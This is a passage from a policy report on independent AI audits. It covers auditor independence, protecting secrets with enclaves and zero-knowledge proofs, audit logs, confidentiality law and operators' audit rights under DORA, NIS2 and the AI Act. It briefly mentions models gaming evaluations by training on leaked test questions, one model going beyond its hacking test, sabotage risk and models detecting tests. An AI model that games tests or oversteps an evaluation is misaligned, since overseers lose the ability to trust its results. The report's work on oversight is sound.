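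The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through industry fees and assign them to audits. This comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, but paying the fees would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. According to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That influence could also reach a clearinghouse under government oversight, so the rules for assigning auditors should be public and hard to change.

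Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of a firm that did poor work. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want standard contract terms, so a developer couldn't shop around for the auditor with the easiest conditions.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
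| Accreditation | Auditors who lack the skills | A skilled auditor may still want to please its client |
| Public registry of audits | Reports that companies hide, overwrite or never produce | A company may claim that the law doesn't cover it |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on the client's fee | The companies that finance the fund may influence who runs it |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | There may be only two or three auditors to choose from |
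| Independent clearinghouse | Company control over both hiring and pay | Developers may opt out, or politicians may interfere |
| Liability for auditors | Careless or dishonest work | Auditors may avoid giving clear opinions |
| Peer review | Mistakes and false findings | Reviewers may go easy on colleagues or share their blind spots |

A registry of audit reports would cost little and would have helped in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Employers or auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. California's planned register lists auditors rather than reports, so it wouldn't solve this problem. To deal with null compliance as well, a registry would need an entry from every company that uses the software, and companies that think the law doesn't apply to them would have to explain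 why.

Albert suspects that the platform auditors withheld opinions partly because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed. A law could make auditors liable for ignoring evidence or inventing results, but not for honest judgements that turn out to be wrong. Koivula and Tlaie put more emphasis on making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, which would give developers a reason to want a demanding audit.

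Most of these measures are weak alone. Duflo and colleagues explain that a plant could secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the results. Re-checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. A fixed fee also has to cover the cost of the work. An AI audit scheme should therefore combine neutral assignment, central payment and re-checks from the start, even if it covers only a few developers.

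### Too few qualified auditors

Every remedy depends on finding people who can do the work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the team that built the system, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. Many people with that expertise work for developers or recently did, and former employees may own shares they can't sell yet.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could therefore leave almost nobody to do the audits, so Uuk wanted the Commission to wait before excluding experts over past jobs. This is a strong objection to a blanket ban. Suppose there were 200 qualified people, of whom 120 had worked for one of four developers, 30 at each. Barring all 120 would leave 80 auditors, while barring people only from auditing their former employer would leave 170 for each audit.

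The narrower rule has a gap, because an auditor who owns shares in one developer might profit from a harsh report on its rival. She could disclose the shares and work with a colleague who has none, so the audit would keep her expertise.

The objection is much weaker against rules on who hires and pays the auditor, because those rules exclude nobody. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use, probably because it paid better. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors could fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia.

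A ban on joining a developer soon after auditing it would exclude nobody from auditing today, but it would make auditing a less attractive career, and audit firms would probably have to pay their staff more to make up for it. Developers could easily afford that through a pooled fund, but a small pump-software supplier could not, so its contributions should depend on its size.

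## Protecting secrets and security during an audit

Neutral assignment and fixed fees can make auditors more honest, but even an honest auditor can leak what a company shows them. Anthropic gave a similar concern as its reason for cutting evidence from METR's November study. An audit involves several kinds of secrets, and a method that protects one kind may not protect another.

The developer's weights are probably the most valuable secret. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't get them back. Trade secrets, such as a training method or the pump supplier's scheduling code, can be easier to take because some can be explained in a sentence. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on these secrets without meaning to. Training data and chat logs may also contain personal data about people who have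 no say in the audit.

An audit produces secrets that need protection. If the auditor finds a sentence that makes the model switch off every pump, attackers could use that sentence until someone fixes the fault. The auditor's test questions must also be kept from the developer, because a model that has trained on them can score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Such leaks can be accidental, since a developer's logs of an outside test could end up in its next set of training data.

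### Letting the auditor look but not copy

In an on-site review, the auditor reads documents in a supervised room or works on one of the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including escorts, staff screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team.

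Inspecting on the company's premises protects weights and documents well, because neither leaves the building. It gives little protection to the auditor's test questions, which have to run on the company's machines. It also slows the auditor down if the company restricts notes and copies, as Illinois allows.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work but consider it largely unfeasible across borders, because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. That is a fair objection to sending a European inspector into a Californian data centre, but a poor reason to turn away evaluators from the developer's own country. METR's staff, for example, already have desks at Anthropic.

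Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system summarise material for the auditor when it is too sensitive to show anyone. The auditor then has to trust the summary, but METR's investigators at OpenAI found that their own AI analysts made mistakes that took time to notice. A sensible condition would be to let the auditor pick a few of the summarised documents at random and read them in full.

A non-disclosure agreement adds a legal penalty for leaking. Unlike a locked room, it can cover what an auditor remembers, but it only deters leaks and does not protect against hackers. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties and time limits, and warn that such agreements must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An agreement that stopped an auditor from telling a regulator about an imminent danger would protect the company while leaving others at risk.

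Auditors who need to study the model's internals can use a restricted interface. For example, an auditor might request the activations at one layer while the model reads a demand forecast. The developer's server computes and returns them, and the weights stay on the server. But the auditor can run only the operations that the interface supports, and the developer can see every request. The returned data can also leak some secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

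### A sealed computer for both sides

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware, so even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Trask and colleagues use one for "double-blind" evaluations, in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
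2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of that software. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to, a step known as attestation.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
4. Either party can black out parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
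5. Both parties approve the run. The enclave then executes it and sends the results to whomever they agreed on.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first use of this method on a leading developer's proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's responses.

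*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, also states flatly that Google cannot see the test prompts. The technical report gives reasons for more caution. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the model from open-source parts in the time they had, so some of the code in the enclave was proprietary, and AVERI had to accept it without a full inspection. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

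An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the company under test. The evaluators still had much better protection than an ordinary account would have given them, since questions sent through an ordinary account reach the developer as plain text. But a suspicious regulator should insist on a different cloud provider, or at least on independent attestation.

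MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone graded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a score. The public therefore learned nothing about the model's safety. This secrecy protects the test, but who may read the results is a separate question.

#### What it costs and where it stops

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia and did not measure it in the pilot. They say the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. A small evaluator could find paying for that work much harder than paying for the computing.

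In the first trial, in 2024, the UK institute and Anthropic tested an enclave with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the institute could see the model's architecture. Hiding parts of the code is meant to prevent both disclosures.

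The 2026 pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, and the protection would have to cover all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted results from one chip may not give an auditor enough information about a system that runs on many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next step.

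Enclaves also make it harder to investigate unexpected results. If the model gives a strange answer, the evaluator may want to write new code to find out why, but the developer has to approve that code before it runs. The pilot also tested only the model's answers, so it gave AVERI black-box access with better secrecy. It did not show whether evaluators can study a frontier model's activations this way.

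Attestation has a simpler use for the water company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its instructions are approved. If the pump supplier used a service like this, the water company could check that tonight's schedule came from the version an auditor had examined, but not whether that version was any good.

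### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. The developer can then prove, for example, that those weights produced a certain answer, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a safer model for the test.

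Checking a proof takes much less time than making one. *VeriLoRA* (2025) tested proofs for a light form of fine-tuning on six models. For the largest, with 13 billion parameters, the developer's computer took 249 seconds to make the proof, and the auditor's took less than four to check it. The timing covers one forward pass, one backward pass and a parameter update, which appears to be a single training step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days to prove, not counting the commitments, which took even longer than the proofs.

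*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers the same range of sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are estimates. The researchers timed individual operations on artificial data and added up the times according to each model's structure. They saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared the machine. *ZKPROV* (2025) is much faster because it proves something narrower, that a response came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. It needs less than a second for up to 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model.

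Even a fast proof covers only the statement it was designed to prove. A developer could prove that its model passed 10,000 pump simulations even if none of them included a burst main. Proofs work best for narrow claims that a company has a reason to fake, such as which model it tested or which data it used. They can't replace an auditor who looks for problems that nobody has described yet.

### Who keeps the logs

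A developer that gives outsiders access to its systems wants a record of what they do, because an evaluator might copy the model's weights or use a version without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack. But a full record contains every test question, and the developer could use those questions to train its next model to pass.

Researchers have tended to protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that one well-known design lets the model's owner read and approve all the audit code, and that two proposals based on zero-knowledge proofs assume the owner sees the whole audit. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off logging, but an invited evaluator has to negotiate for this.

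The two sides can compromise because model weights are far larger than test questions. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. If the developer lets no more than 100 megabytes a day leave the test environment, an evaluator would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to copy the model. The developer can enforce this limit by recording who connected, when, and how much data they took out, without reading any of it. Tlaie and Farrell recommend such bandwidth limits for remote evaluations.

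A cap on data volume does not protect the test, because a thousand questions of 500 characters each take up only half a megabyte. The evaluator needs to hide the content itself. It could keep the detailed log, encrypted, and send the developer a fingerprint of it every day. If the developer later had grounds to suspect misuse, a neutral expert could open the relevant part and use the fingerprint to check whether the evaluator had altered it.

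Someone has to log what the model does during an audit. When Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its hacking test at the UK institute, people needed a record to find out whom it had affected. If the developer's logging is off and the evaluator's is poor, an accident like this could go unexplained.

This compromise leaves some risk on both sides. A small trade secret can leak under any volume limit, and a malicious evaluator could misuse the model for days before anyone had grounds to open the log.

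### Deciding who may read the findings

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. If an auditor found a sentence that made an AI system switch off water pumps, the developer would get the exact words, the regulator enough detail to check the repair, and the public a general description. Water companies would need an early warning, but they don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

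ISED also wants evaluators to keep much of their test material private but publish how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators can use the private questions to detect contamination. If a model gets 95% on the published questions and 70% on equally hard private ones, it has probably trained on the published set. However, keeping questions private prevents other researchers from fully repeating the test.

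Auditors can protect personal data by adding a little random noise to the statistics they publish, so that nobody can work out one person's record. This technique, called differential privacy, can also hide rare failures. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to three people in a million, the published figures might not show it, so the auditor should investigate such cases under secure conditions before releasing any totals.

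Redactions are easier to trust if an outsider has read the redacted text. Anthropic gave METR the full version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its four-company study, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cuts it flagged. Readers have to trust METR on this, but without its review they would have to trust the companies themselves. A law could require every redacted audit report to include a statement like METR's, at almost no cost.

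### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the secrets they obtain, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

A company could cite the words "strictly necessary" to argue for a narrower request, but it can't use Article 78 to refuse all access, because most of the article covers how authorities must treat information they already have. Among other things, the article requires confidentiality to protect the effectiveness of inspections and audits, which gives regulators a good argument for keeping their own test questions secret.

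The duty has exceptions. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and criminal law can still require people to give evidence. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. If an inspector found that the pump software could empty a tank, the inspector would still have to keep the supplier's code from the water company, but the authority could warn the company about the danger.

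### Source code in trade agreements

Several trade agreements restrict governments from demanding source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bans its members from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. But a regulator or court can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as it guards against leaks. Mexico would probably break the agreement if it made every foreign pump-software firm hand over its code before making a sale, but not if a regulator asked for the code while investigating why a tank ran dry.

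The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar ban but limits it to mass-market software and expressly excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The 2020 agreement between the EU and the UK has a broader ban that is not tied to sales. Its exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect the safety of users online. Governments can also invoke the agreement's general and security exceptions for certification schemes. A safety regulator outside those groups would have to rely on the general exceptions, which makes a dispute more likely.

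These agreements limit blanket demands for source code much more than they limit audits. Inspections under the AI Act are fairly unlikely to breach them, because Article 74 already requires inspectors to give reasons and try other methods before they ask for code. The clauses also don't mention model weights. Nobody writes weights as code, so a developer would struggle to argue that a ban on demanding source code covers them.

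### How nuclear inspectors handle secret technology

Developers might still argue that frontier models are too dangerous to show to outsiders. The nuclear industry has faced the same problem for decades. Gas centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

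Countries with centrifuge technology agreed in the early 1980s to let international inspectors into their centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year. Operators can set the route and cover sensitive equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 model agreement for wider inspections calls this "managed access". A country may use it to protect commercial secrets, but may not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

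Nuclear inspections are an imperfect comparison for AI audits because inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples without learning how a centrifuge works, whereas an auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested may have to study the secret technology itself. Assessments of medical devices are closer to AI audits in this respect. Tlaie and Farrell note that EU law requires outside assessment of high-risk devices, and that assessors often review the algorithms, the training data and how the manufacturer validated them. A manufacturer that refuses can't sell the device.

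Stolen frontier weights could do far more harm than a heart monitor's stolen code, so an AI developer can reasonably demand stricter vetting and better security than a device maker would. It can also refuse to copy its weights to an evaluator's servers. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights just so the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. Refusing to run an evaluator's analysis on the developer's own computers is much harder to justify, because the weights never leave those computers.

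## Where infrastructure operators get audit rights over suppliers

An EU inspector can, under certain conditions, demand the source code of a water company's pump software. The company itself has no such power, yet it has to answer to its own regulator if a tank runs dry. It usually can't excuse itself by saying that another firm wrote the software.

Operators have good reason to want to inspect what they buy. About a third of technology failures in EU finance began with outside companies, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

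An operator's right to inspect a supplier normally comes from the contract between them. Some laws require operators to include an audit clause, but most only require them to manage supplier risk and don't specify how. Finance has the most developed rules.

### The clause that banks must have

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, whoever runs its computers. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and tell its regulator when it plans a new one for a "critical or important" function, which broadly means one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with its licence.

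Article 30 sets minimum terms for every technology contract. For example, the supplier must help with incidents at no extra cost, or at a price fixed in advance, and cooperate with the bank's regulators. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include:

- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator
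- the right to copy relevant documents on site, if they are critical to the supplier's operations
- the supplier's full cooperation during inspections
- the supplier's participation in the bank's penetration tests, which simulate real attacks
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

A bank that uses a frontier model to decide which payments to block as fraud would probably need all of this, but it would need only the basic terms if it used the same model to draft marketing emails.

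The supplier can't grant these rights in the main contract and take them back in its terms of service, because Article 30 bars any other agreement or policy from impeding them. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the arrangement stops its regulator from supervising it effectively.

DORA requires the bank, not the supplier, to include the clause, so a supplier that refuses it isn't breaking the law. But EU banks can't lawfully buy the service for that function without the clause, so a supplier that wants their business has to accept it. When a water company asks for the same terms on its own, the supplier can more easily refuse and offer only its standard contract.

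#### What "unrestricted" leaves open

Under DORA, a financial firm and its supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers. The smallest financial firms can also agree to leave the audit to an independent third party, but the supplier appoints it, which brings back the problem of companies choosing their own auditors.

The bank must also decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to cover. For technically complex services, it must check that its auditors have the necessary skills. DORA lets banks use a shared pool of auditors, which should help while so few people can audit a frontier model.

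Someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, how a telecoms company could grant "unrestricted" access when Finnish law restricts who may see the data it carries (*DORA 134*). EIOPA rejected the question because its question service doesn't deal with doubts about whether the law itself is correct. Suppliers and banks therefore have to resolve such conflicts themselves.

A similar dispute could arise if the bank wanted to study the fraud model's activations to find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The bank could cite the word "unrestricted". The developer could reply that Article 30 frames the audit right as part of monitoring the supplier's performance, and that DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and running. Articles 28 and 30 don't mention models or weights, so a bank that wants white-box access would be wise to specify it in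 the contract.

### Public inspection of the biggest suppliers

A single bank can do little to supervise a cloud company that serves thousands of other customers. DORA therefore lets the three EU agencies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and inspect them directly. When designating a supplier, the agencies consider how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, and how easily those customers could switch.

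The European Supervisory Authorities began with the contract registers that financial firms have to keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms.

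For each designated supplier, one of the agencies acts as "Lead Overseer". It can demand documents, question the supplier's representatives, enter and seal premises, and examine any system that contributes to services for financial firms. It normally gives notice of an inspection, but not if that would make the inspection pointless. The suppliers pay for this oversight through fees.

A supplier that withholds information or resists an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day, or €100 million over six months. But the penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspection and then ignores the recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the Lead Overseer can publicly name it if the explanation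 is inadequate.

The strongest sanction falls on the customers: as a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service until the supplier deals with the risk. The threat is serious, but regulators may hesitate to use it when banks can't easily replace the supplier, and such suppliers are the most likely to be designated.

DORA is also weaker outside the EU. The Lead Overseer can inspect premises in the United States only if the supplier consents and the American authorities don't object. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, but the subsidiary might not have the systems or staff that inspectors need to see. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud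 providers.

### How far DORA covers AI suppliers

DORA has no separate category for AI. It applies to "ICT services". Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, an annotated copy of the law, defines these as digital and data services provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A model that a bank queries over the internet fits this definition. If the bank downloads free weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer probably provides no ongoing service, so the bank may have no supplier to audit.

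Many banks will use a frontier model through another company, as the water company does. EU rules adopted in 2025 require a bank's contract with its supplier to extend the bank's audit rights to subcontractors that support a critical or important function. The agencies also count indirect reliance when they decide which suppliers to designate, so they could designate a developer even if few banks had a contract with it.

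None of the 19 companies on the 2025 list is mainly a developer of AI models. Banks that use a model through Google Cloud or Microsoft may benefit from the oversight of those companies, because inspections can cover every system that contributes to the service. Developers that sell directly to banks have so far not been subject to this oversight.

That could change soon. At a meeting on DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also describes this as something supervisors expect rather than something they have decided. But the agencies update the list every year and could add a developer without a new law.

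Direct supervision would let public inspectors enter a developer's premises, a power that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't expressly provide. But its purpose would be narrower, because the Lead Overseer assesses the risk that a supplier's technology poses to financial firms, including its security, reliability and incident handling. A developer with excellent backups could do well in such an assessment even if its model blocked legitimate payments.

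### Energy, water, transport and health

Operators in these sectors have weaker rules to rely on. The table compares them with those for finance.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they require for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | An audit clause for critical or important functions |
| NIS2 Directive | Larger EU operators in energy, water, transport, health and other sectors | Risk management |
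| CIP-013 | Companies that run the main US electricity grid | A risk management plan |
| UK NIS Regulations | Major UK operators in energy, drinking water, transport and health | Risk management |
| UK financial rules | Banks and insurers | An audit clause for important outsourcing |

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires operators to manage the security of their supply chains, including their relationships with direct suppliers. They have to consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and how securely it develops its products. Hospitals, railways and water companies all have this duty, but the directive doesn't oblige them to secure audit rights. It also concentrates on direct suppliers, so a water company would have to examine the firm that sells its pump software before the developer of the AI model in that software.

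The directive does give regulators strong powers over the operators themselves, including on-site inspections and security audits. A regulator could ask the water company how it knows its supplier is secure. A company with no right to inspect the supplier might have only the supplier's assurances to show.

More detailed EU rules from 2024 require certain companies, including cloud and managed service providers, to include in their supplier contracts, "where appropriate", a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports. These rules don't apply to water companies as such, so a large cloud provider has a clearer duty to consider an audit clause than a drinking water company does. The rules for electricity are closer to those for finance, because a 2024 EU code on cybersecurity for cross-border power flows calls for procurement recommendations that include a right to audit how suppliers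 design and make their products.

**CIP-013**, a mandatory US standard, requires grid companies to have a plan for supply-chain risks to their more important control systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how a vendor reports security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company checks that software is genuine, and how it controls a vendor's remote access. A senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

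Under a note in the standard, the company does not have to prove what a contract's actual terms are or whether the vendor keeps to them. A grid company can therefore still comply if a vendor refuses its request for an audit right. The standard also covers cybersecurity, so it would be of little help to a company worried that an AI forecast is wrong.

American water companies have no equivalent standard. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including their computers, but not to audit suppliers. The early access to frontier models that the June 2026 executive order encourages doesn't require such audits either.

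In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems they rely on. Regulators can inspect the operators, but the regulations don't give operators a right to inspect their suppliers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers and supervise them directly. The water company might then benefit from a regulator's inspection of its supplier, as banks do under DORA, but it would not gain an audit right of its own.

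The UK again has stronger rules for finance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects their contracts for important outsourcing to include access and audit rights. The Treasury can also designate critical suppliers for direct oversight by financial regulators.

The difference between finance and the other sectors is hard to justify by the harm at stake, since a failed payment system and contaminated water can both do enormous damage. Finance probably has stricter rules because its regulators have dealt with outsourcing for longer and its largest firms can afford the audits. A small water company might struggle to use an unrestricted audit right even if the law gave it one, which is an argument for shared audits.

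### What the AI Act gives an operator

The AI Act does not fill the gap, although it deals specifically with AI and covers critical infrastructure. Its duties for high-risk systems will help operators in several ways once they apply, but they will not give operators a general right to audit suppliers.

Article 13 requires the supplier to give the operator instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate and secure it proved in testing, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. The instructions must also describe how people should oversee the system and how to collect and interpret its logs. If the supplier knows that the pump scheduler becomes unreliable when two level sensors fail together, it should include this in the instructions. But Article 13 gives the water company no right to see the tests behind the supplier's summary or to repeat them on the supplier's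 computers.

The written agreement required by Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act binds only the supplier and the companies whose models or components it uses. Most publishers of open-source components are exempt. An infrastructure operator that uses the supplier's system, such as a water company, has no right to read the agreement. The Act now ties the agreement's content to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the supplier could demand better access as testing methods improve, although Article 25 also protects trade secrets.

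Article 26 mostly adds to the operator's work. The water company must:

- follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

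The last duty could leave a gap if the scheduler runs on the supplier's servers, because the water company may not control the most useful logs. The company would then need a contract to get the records of a system it has to monitor.

An operator that suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which has the inspection powers the operator lacks. This could work well after an accident, but the authority decides whether to investigate, and it would not share the supplier's secrets with the operator. The European Commission also has to publish guidelines on how Articles 25 and 26 apply. It could use them to explain what access an operator needs to monitor a system properly, although guidelines can't create a new right.

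### New York asks utilities what they use

A regulator needs to know which operators use AI, and for what, before it can ask sensible questions about their suppliers. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission issued an order giving the state's electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to submit "a complete inventory" of their uses of AI and disclose their AI policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

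The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set. A pump scheduler qualifies, even if its supplier says it only saves electricity. In this respect the order is broader than the EU's high-risk category, which depends on whether the software is a safety component.

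Utilities must also state whether they use generative AI or older kinds of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The article reports that they will have to file twice a year, whereas Utility Dive mentions only the initial inventory. Regular reports would be much more useful than a single inventory, because a supplier can add a frontier model to an existing product in an ordinary update.

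New York's review of utilities' AI use is so far closer to a survey than to the audit described in the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The utilities describe their own systems, and the commission has said it will judge their procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The reported terms don't include testing the systems or inspecting the companies that supply them.

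The order could still improve operators' access. A utility that has to explain how it controls a product may discover that it can't, and then ask its supplier for more information. If several utilities report that the same supplier refuses to answer questions, the commission will have evidence for a rule requiring an audit clause. It will have much less evidence if the utilities list their products without saying what they couldn't find out.

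### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They advise operators to find out where suppliers have built AI into equipment, demand transparency about how that AI works, keep people responsible for decisions and make sure the equipment can fail safely.

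The agencies especially advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind the pump schedule, make safety decisions in control systems. A water company that followed this advice would let the model propose a schedule but rely for safety on conventional alarms, which it can test without the supplier's permission.

The guidance is voluntary, so a supplier can ignore a customer that cites it. It is more useful before the sale, when the water company can still choose another supplier that offers better access. Wilden reports that utilities are not using AI more widely partly because they can't audit what some systems produce, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to offer more access. But a utility that has already built its operations around one product has lost most of its bargaining power.

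## How an operator's audit clause works along the supply chain

A water company that negotiates an audit clause before buying its pump software has to anticipate what might go wrong. Two published templates can help. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are terms public bodies can attach to a contract for an AI system. The Commission calls them a working document, not its official position. Private buyers can adapt them clause by clause, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

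The other template is *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024), from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a group of US financial firms and trade associations. It recommends terms for contracts between financial firms and cloud providers.

| Part of the clause | EU model clauses | FSSCC's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | The buyer, or an independent auditor it appoints | The financial firm and its regulators |
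| When | Once a calendar year, or after a "Substantial Modification" | At least once a year |
| What the auditor gets | Information, staff interviews and access to the supplier's premises | Evidence about all the provider's controls, and access to key facilities in person or remotely |
| Who pays | The buyer, including the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds a breach | The provider, for reports on outages and critical vulnerabilities |
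| Faults | The buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs | The provider explains the root cause of every outage |
| Subcontractors | No right to audit them | Audit rights over critical ones, and 180 days' notice of new ones |
| End of a service | Left to the main contract | At least 18 months' notice |

An audit under the EU clauses checks whether the supplier is keeping its promises, so the promises have to be specific. The buyer states the required accuracy in an annex. If the water company writes only "high accuracy", its auditor has nothing to measure. It should instead write that no tank may fall below 30% in an agreed set of tests, including one where a level sensor fails. The supplier has to meet that standard until the contract ends, so it would be in breach if the schedules later fell short, even if it had not changed its code.

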